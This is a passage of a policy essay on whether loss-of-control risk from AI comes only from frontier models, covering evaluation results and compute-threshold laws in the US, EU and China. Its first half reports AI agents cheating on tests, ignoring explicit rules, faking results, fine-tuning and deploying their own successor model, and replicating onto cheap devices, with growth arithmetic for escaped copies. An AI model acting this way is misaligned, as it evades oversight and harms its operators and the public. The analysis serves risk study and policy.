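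OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly *less* likely than Sol to take unauthorized or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. Both results could be right, because a model might behave better in ordinary work and still go further when it has a difficult hacking task and its filters are off. Neither test alone shows how obedient a model is in general.

The frontier's advantage is clearer when a model has to break into a well-defended system. AISI's Zero Energy range simulates a company network that is much better protected than those in its earlier ranges. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research part of the network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Sol was only a few months older than Astra. The models were told to attack, so the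 test doesn't show whether they would do so uninvited. They also started from a better position than AISI had intended, and no human defenders were watching.

Such results don't show that frontier models misbehave more often than others, because people test frontier models the most. Leading developers and government institutes run thousands of agents on difficult tasks, keep the records and sometimes let outsiders read them. The Decoder reported that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents disobeyed users, broke out of test environments or faked results. Someone who runs an open model at home may keep no records, so researchers would probably never learn of similar behaviour there.

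### Whether bad behaviour needs a capable model

A model can break rules without being among the most capable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it took forbidden shortcuts in AISI's hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that the older GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives lower figures for two newer models, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. AISI concludes that how developers train a model strongly affects how often it cheats.

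All the models in that comparison came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it doesn't show how small models behave. But the likely cause is a training mistake that other developers could also make if they train models to complete difficult tasks. Wiblin, discussing a METR report on AI systems inside AI companies, says that developers reward models for convincing people that a problem has been solved, by whatever means the models can find.

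Irregular, the security firm that tested GLM-5.3's hacking, also tested whether the model followed restrictions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly output memorised code after Irregular had told it not to, and used that code to reach correct answers. This shows that an open-weight model will sometimes break an explicit rule to complete a task, although reciting memorised code is far less serious than attacking another company. Irregular advises organisations to test for such rule-breaking before giving open-weight models more access.

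Harmful tendencies have appeared in much smaller models too. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Turner and colleagues found this in models with only 0.5 billion parameters, so a model doesn't have to be highly capable to acquire undesirable tendencies. However, people had deliberately trained these models on the bad examples. The tendencies are also dangerous only in combination with other abilities, and a model that small may give alarming answers but can't carry out a long plan.

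Open weights may also give an agent more opportunity to act on such tendencies. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent had a routine software-maintenance task and access to the open-weight model that powered the software. The agent fine-tuned that model and deployed the new version without being told to. The same model powered future copies of the agent, so the agent had changed its own successors. These were controlled experiments, and Irregular found that the agent's environment affected how likely it was to do this. An agent running on a closed model through a company's service would normally have no access to its own weights.

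### What self-copying tests measure

Several researchers have tested whether models can copy themselves. In the basic test, they give an agent access to its own files and a suitable computer, ask it to make a working copy, and check whether the copy runs. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues reported that mid-sized open-weight models could copy themselves.

Critics consider it easy for an agent to copy itself because the task is mostly ordinary system administration. The agent has to find files, move them and start a program, which many coding agents can do. The hard parts of surviving without permission are finding more computers, paying for them or breaking into them, and continuing to run after people notice. A test leaves out all of these if it provides a computer and nobody tries to stop the agent.

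AISI's RepliBench benchmark separately tests the abilities involved in replication, such as obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, running copies on new computers and keeping them running. This is more informative than a single yes or no because it can show, for example, that a model is good at copying files but can't obtain a computer. However, passing every part separately wouldn't prove that a model could combine them.

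In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman examined a harder version of the problem in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They studied whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do all of them in sequence. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

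GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole self-replication process, but only in simplified tests. Anthropic had removed some of the security steps, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* adds that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to finish.

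In October, GLM-5.2 could finish the simplified test but was far too large for a television box, and the models small enough for cheap devices couldn't finish it. Anthropic got 15 television boxes to run a relatively large model together, but slowly. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level on these tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and thought small replicators might be possible soon afterwards. This forecast comes from a company that competes with open-weight developers, and it concerns the simplified tests. Even so, it implies that the necessary ability is much closer to that of ordinary models than to the frontier.

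### Surviving without taking over

The asymmetry argument is weakest if a system only has to survive. In 2024 METR described a scenario called *rogue replication*, in which many AI systems of modest ability keep running outside anyone's control without taking over the world. They could do this without defeating the best AI systems or human institutions, as long as they found new computers at least as fast as people removed them from old ones.

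A simple calculation shows what this requires. If the number of copies would double every D days with nobody interfering, it keeps growing unless people remove more than a share

1 − 2^(−1/D)

of the copies each day. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap devices to take days to double. If it took five days, people would have to remove about 13% of the copies every day to stop it from growing. If it took ten days, 7% would be enough. The first figure would be easy to reach inside a company that watches its network closely, but much harder for millions of household devices whose owners never check them.

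A criminal network called Kimwolf included more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025, Cybernews reports. Malicious software can therefore spread very widely without advanced AI. A replicator that used AI could also work out how to use unfamiliar devices, and it would have no central server for the authorities to shut down.

Zhou and Freeman suggest making devices harder to infect, but also preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay". Cybernews quotes them describing one possible form as a slow "digital slime mold" on insecure computers. They also mention a stronger model that breaks into data centres quickly, and one that cheats people out of money to buy computing power. The data-centre version would probably need abilities closer to the frontier.

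A population of slow, weak agents that nobody could eliminate would be a loss of control, but not necessarily a catastrophe. If the agents only copied themselves and stole some computing power, they would be a nuisance of a kind that already exists, though harder to remove. To cause mass deaths or the collapse of critical systems, they would also need to have and use the abilities that make misuse dangerous, such as the ability to hack a power grid.

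Self-spreading agents that start with a weak model might not stay weak, because an agent that can replace its own model could switch to a better open-weight model when one is released. Irregular's coding agent replaced its model in an experiment, but nobody has shown a self-spreading population doing this in the real world. If that became possible, the first model's ability would matter much less than the ability of the best model anyone could download later.

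### Whether cheaper models reach the necessary level

If loss of control requires a fixed level of ability, cheaper models will eventually reach it, as they do with fixed levels of hacking ability. Irregular found that GLM-5.3's progress on attacks with several dependent stages resembled earlier progress by closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That was about eight months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. If the required level were GPT-6 Astra's ability to break into Zero Energy, an equivalent open model would arrive between January and May 2027, assuming a lag of four to eight months. It could take longer, because open models have been further behind on long, difficult attacks than on short tasks.

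The fixed-level answer fits survival on insecure devices best, since many owners will never improve their security. It fits a takeover badly, because a system trying to seize power in 2028 would face whatever AI systems its opponents had in 2028. If open models always stayed six months behind, each new one could be more capable than every model of the year before and still be weaker than the systems opposing it. In a takeover, a model's rank therefore matters more than its absolute ability, which supports the view that a sudden takeover would have to begin at or near the frontier.

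This protection works only if defenders can use the stronger systems. When Hugging Face analysed the attack in July, it tried American frontier models, but their guardrails hindered the work. It used GLM-5.2 instead, as Axios reported. So a weaker open model helped defend against stronger closed ones that were out of their developer's control. A hospital or a small power company might have no AI system defending it.

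The stronger systems also have to be trustworthy. If the leading models sometimes cheat, attack outside targets or cooperate when their developer has forbidden it, people can't simply assign them to guard against weaker ones. The third step of the asymmetry argument depends on the leading developers first solving much of the control problem in their own models. If they fail, the frontier becomes the most likely source of a takeover, and people also lose their strongest defense against weaker models.

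The slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't depend on a contest of this kind, because people would hand over authority to AI systems voluntarily. Sabotage is an intermediate case, because it needs a model that can do the work and conceal the damage, in an organisation that trusts it. Frontier models are likely to get such positions first, but may keep them after better models appear.

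Weaker models may be individually less likely to escape control, but many more people may run them. Suppose one laboratory's best model has a 1% chance of escaping control in a year, while a weaker open model has a one in 100,000 chance with each of 10,000 operators. If those chances are independent, the weaker model has about a 9.5% chance of escaping from at least one operator. But if it lacks an ability it needs to escape, the chance is zero for all 10,000 operators until someone adds that ability or publishes a better model.

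## Which systems the laws for the largest developers cover

The laws that now address catastrophic AI risk apply almost entirely to the laboratories that develop the most capable models. Which models they cover depends mainly on training compute, and the American laws impose most of their duties only on companies with large revenues. A government that was also worried about 10,000 privately run copies of a weaker model would need rules for their operators too.

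### Three states with nearly the same law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many kinds of task. Anyone who trains or begins to train a covered model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

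All frontier developers must publish basic information when they release a model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments, and report regularly to the state on the risks of using their models internally. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up that used investors' money to train a frontier model before it had much revenue would have the basic duties but would not face that penalty.

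New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill combined the 10^26 threshold with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation for distillation cost more than $5 million. The governor negotiated an amendment and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law uses California's definition of a frontier model and no longer mentions distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also introduced the $500 million revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for each later one. Dropping distilled models probably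 matters more than lowering the fines, because distillation is one of the main ways a cheap model can acquire an expensive one's abilities.

New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's universities and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a statement with the state identifying themselves and their main owners.

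Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of each large developer. No other state requires one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits would start in 2028 under a version of the bill from before final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

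Congress could still override all three laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California can let companies meet SB 53's incident-reporting requirement by following an equivalent federal rule. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and the New York amendment and the Illinois law came after the order.

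The federal government has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Nobody can enforce it in court, and it does not cover companies that did not sign.

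### The European Union's threshold and its alternatives

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

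An annex to the Act lists what the European Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, test results, and how many people use the model. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can also be decisive. On paper, then, the EU could respond to a cheap model that had become dangerous, or to an ordinary one that thousands of companies relied on.

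Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, although models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Lesser duties apply to other general-purpose models. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10^23 operations, and the ability to generate language, images or video, as the usual sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers who release a model without systemic risk under a free licence, with its weights and other details public, are exempt from much of the paperwork, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

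Someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original did. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* adds that the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third figure comes from Commission guidelines that aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

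### Six systems under these laws

The table shows how these rules apply to six kinds of system, assuming that the closed model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and that its developer has enough revenue to count as large.

| System | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act | Enforcement abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier model used only inside its company | The developer must follow a safety framework and report internal risks and serious incidents | Duties for the developer only if the internal use supports a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU | Difficult unless the developer has staff, assets or customers in the jurisdiction |
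| GLM-5.3 | Probably none | Z.ai needs at least a copyright policy and a data summary, and has full duties if the model poses systemic risk | The EU could restrict sales but could not recall downloaded copies |
| An individual's fine-tuned copy of GLM-5.3 | None | Almost certainly none | No duty to enforce |
| Open model with 20 billion parameters | None | The developer needs a copyright policy and a data summary | Mainly through companies that host or sell it in the EU |
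| Biological design tool | Almost certainly none | Probably none | No duty to enforce |
| Security firm's scaffold on another company's model | None for the firm | Rules for AI systems, which depend on how people use the product | Only if the firm does business in the EU |

Only the closed frontier model clearly brings duties aimed at catastrophic risk. Even for that model, the reporting duty has gaps, as the July attack on Hugging Face shows. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, and nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, but the law excludes deception in tests designed to produce it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking rather than to produce deception, so the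 exclusion might not apply, but a company could still reasonably argue that it had nothing to report.

The Chinese model GLM-5.3 falls outside the state laws because its training used fewer than 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, and reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10^26. GLM-5.3 is therefore not a "frontier model" under California law, although it built browser exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

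Whether GLM-5.3 passed the EU's threshold is harder to tell. Training a language model takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token of text, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses at a time and D is the number of training tokens. Many large models use only a small part of their network for each token. If a model of GLM-5.3's size used 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters at a time and learned from 30 trillion tokens, its training would take 7.2 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold. Further training could push it over. If it stayed below, the Commission could still designate it.

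SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. An individual who fine-tuned a copy of a model above 10^26 operations would seem not to become a frontier developer either, since another company supplied most of the computation.

The threshold in the EU's one-third rule is also far above the amount of computation a serious attacker would need. OpenAI's study of malicious fine-tuning imagined an attacker with a million dollars to spend on computation. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, that attacker could buy about 7 × 10^23 operations. This is about a fifth of the amount needed to become a provider by modifying a model trained with 10^25 operations. The rule spares honest businesses that adapt models, as intended, but it also means that legal responsibility for a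 fine-tuned model rarely passes to the person who made it dangerous.

Training an open model with 20 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^24 operations if the model used every parameter for each token. That is well above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models and far below its threshold for systemic risk. The size of the company that trained the model makes no difference. Under SB 53, OpenAI's framework has to cover the company's frontier models, but not a small model that it gives away.

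Biological design tools are outside the American laws for another reason. A tool that was trained only on protein or gene sequences and produces only such sequences is probably not a foundation model, no matter how much computation its training used. The EU's definition also requires generality, and the AI Act exempts models that serve only scientific research.

The security firm's scaffold also falls between the categories. EU law normally treats a model connected to tools as an AI system, so the firm may have duties if customers use the product in a high-risk area such as critical infrastructure. Those duties don't depend on whether the scaffold has made an ordinary model dangerous. The Commission could examine the underlying model more closely because of the extra ability, but the duties would then fall on that model's developer.

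Enforcement against a foreign developer depends mostly on what the developer wants from the regulator's market. Courts generally don't collect fines for another country's regulators. The EU can require a foreign developer of a systemic-risk model to appoint a representative in the Union, and it can restrict the model's sale there. Z.ai sells access to its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), so pressure on those companies could affect Z.ai. But a regulator has very little leverage over a developer who publishes a model anonymously and sells nothing.

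### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the main case for using training compute as the measure. More training compute usually makes a model more capable, and developers can estimate the amount before they begin. It is also easy to measure, fairly hard to disguise and closely related to cost, so a threshold leaves out people with little money. California's instructions for updating its own definition similarly require state officials to prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

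Heim and Koessler recommend using training compute only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve a closer look. They say the precautions a developer must take should then depend on test results. The EU's approach is fairly close to this, because a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can argue that it lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can add models below that threshold. The state laws exclude a model under 10^26 based on compute alone, with no further assessment.

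*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Falcon, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, did worse on standard tests than a 2024 version of Llama 3 with 8 billion. Better data, fine-tuning, distillation and more computation at the time of use can all improve a model without a larger training run. Sara Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, which builds language models, so she had some professional interest in the rules, but her examples are public and easy to check.

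Hooker's objection is strongest over a period of years. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the training compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that first requires 10^26 operations would require 10^25 about 15 months later and 10^23 in just under four years. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, those reductions would take about two years and a little over six years. A fixed threshold would still cover large new models but would miss more and more models with the same ability. Raising the threshold to follow the frontier, as California's yearly review might do, would cause it to miss even more of them.

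The state laws count a developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so training after the main run can carry a model over the threshold. But the amount of training is a poor measure of what the model learned. Z.ai greatly improved GLM-5.2's ability to build exploits without a new base model, and a threshold would not distinguish that training from the same amount of training on poetry.

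None of these thresholds counts inference compute. Davidson and colleagues estimated that choosing the best of 100 answers to a mathematical problem helps as much as a 26-fold increase in training compute. At that rate, a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26 on such problems while staying under both the European and the American thresholds. Each answer would take far more compute to produce, and the gain might not carry over to other tasks. Lawmakers could count inference as well, but an attacker would run most of it after the model's release, where the developer can't see it.

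Compute is still a reasonably good way to find the companies most likely to develop a new ability first. In practice, though, the state laws use it to decide which models are safe to ignore, and it is a poor test for that.

### Lower thresholds and the cost to small developers

Lowering the threshold is the simplest repair, but it would not fully solve the problem. At the prices assumed above, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, 10^25 cost $14 million and 10^23 cost $140,000. If California moved its threshold to 10^25, it would cover the largest Chinese models and many more American ones, although developers with revenue under $500 million would still have only the basic duties. Even a threshold of 10^23, which would reach university laboratories and small companies, would miss someone who fine-tuned a downloaded model for a few hundred dollars. Limiting computation at the time of use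 wouldn't solve the problem either, since Puri found that some legitimate work needs more computation than the attacks he studied.

A lower threshold for one field is more promising. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The largest version of Evo 2, one of the models behind the bacteriophage genomes, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual formula, its training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, more than 20 times the biological threshold but far below the general one. AlphaFold 2 took only about 3 × 10^21 by Epoch AI's estimate, which is below both thresholds. The lower threshold also wouldn't have applied to chemistry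 tools trained on molecules, because molecules aren't biological sequences.

The case for exempting small developers is that compliance has large fixed costs. Suppose a safety framework, a yearly audit and the staff to manage them cost $2 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million and 40% for one with $5 million. These costs might drive the small company out of business, or lead it to stop publishing research, even though its models are probably harmless. California's legislature said it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

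The argument for exempting smaller developers is strong for reporting duties like SB 53's. It is weaker for cheap precautions, such as testing an open-weight model for dangerous abilities before publishing it, because the release can't be undone whatever the developer's size. Broader duties could also achieve only so much, because someone fine-tuning a model for crime would not publish a safety framework, though honest start-ups and universities would comply.

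### Triggers based on what a model can do

A law could instead apply to any model with a dangerous ability. The EU's power to designate models works partly like this, and it is the only one of these existing rules that could plausibly cover GLM-5.3 if its training fell below the threshold. But the EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission must adjust its thresholds to reflect the state of the art. A model as capable as GLM-5.3 might therefore meet the standard in 2026 and fall short in 2028, although it could still attack the same unrepaired software.

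An absolute trigger would avoid this. The law could cover every general-purpose model that builds working browser exploits at more than a fixed rate in an official test, whatever newer models could do. But the developer would not know whether the law applied until late in training, and poor elicitation could produce a falsely low score. With an open-weight model, the official score would also miss abilities that other people add later. Regulators could reduce these problems by using a low compute threshold to decide who has to test and the results to decide what happens next, much as Heim and Koessler propose. The test would have to come before the weights are published, because a duty that begins afterward can do little.

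### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft proposal that combines several triggers. It would add 40 technologies to the country's export controls, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk reports that the draft covers AI with hacking capabilities, which it places among the controls meant mainly to protect state security. A commerce ministry spokesperson quoted by The Straits Times cited the risk that non-state groups would use the technology to attack critical infrastructure.

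For large models, the draft would require an export licence for the weights and core technology if any of three conditions holds:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- the model ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as performance, specialised ability, safety or how often people use it

The rule would be narrower if, as The Straits Times reports, the parameter and ranking tests apply only to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose disclosure could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

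These triggers cover models that a compute threshold misses. Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models exceed 2 trillion parameters, although none has reached 10^26 operations. The ranking test could cover a middling model that very many people use. But the parameter test is easy to evade, because a developer can build a slightly smaller model. The ranking test has the usual weakness of relative measures, and the draft doesn't say which organisation's rankings count.

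The controls would have little effect on models that are already public. GLM-5.3 would remain available because Z.ai has no model above 2 trillion parameters and the draft excludes technology that developers have already published. Open-source exports could receive automatic licences, so the effect on future open-weight models depends on how officials use their discretion. ChinaTalk warns that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. However, the export registration form has a question about transfers made without a contract, which may include publishing weights.

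The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) reports that registration became compulsory immediately, even for exports already under way, while the rest of the draft was open for comment until 15 November. CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026) cites a source who told Reuters that China could approve the controls by the end of 2026. Such controls can reach Chinese developers in ways that California and the EU can't. But because they restrict exports, they would not by themselves make a model safer for users inside China.

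### Duties on companies, suppliers and software makers

The revenue test in the state laws is a partial step towards Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies instead of models, but revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can do. A company that raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing would not be a large frontier developer, while a company with steady sales and a weaker model could be one. Ball and Ramakrishnan's measure, spending on AI research, would correct this but still leave out a small firm that adapts a downloaded model.

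Rules for suppliers can reach that firm because they apply at a point every attacker has to pass. Compulsory screening by DNA suppliers is the clearest example. It would apply equally to someone advised by a frontier model, someone with an old open-weight model, and a trained biologist with no AI. Its main weakness is that a buyer could order from a company in a country without such a rule. A buyer could also make the DNA with a benchtop machine.

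Cloud providers are another possible checkpoint. Executive Order 14110 also asked for rules requiring them to report foreign customers who trained large models. Similar checks on customers who *run* models could help with GLM-5.3, since most people need rented servers or a hosted copy to use it. Providers could verify identities and suspend accounts that attack other networks. But attackers have already used stolen keys to get into other people's accounts, and a well-funded group can buy its own machines. The checks would also miss small models that run on a laptop. To tell attackers from security testers, providers would have to monitor their customers' work, and many businesses would resist that.

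Software makers can reduce the harm from all of these models by repairing flaws faster. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to handle known flaws and provide security updates. On the original timetable, its main duties begin in December 2027. It covers routers and phones, whose slow updates worried Epoch AI's researchers. It largely exempts volunteers who write free software, including some of the software that much of the internet depends on. Updates also help only once they are installed, and many organisations were slow to install them even for the PHP flaws.
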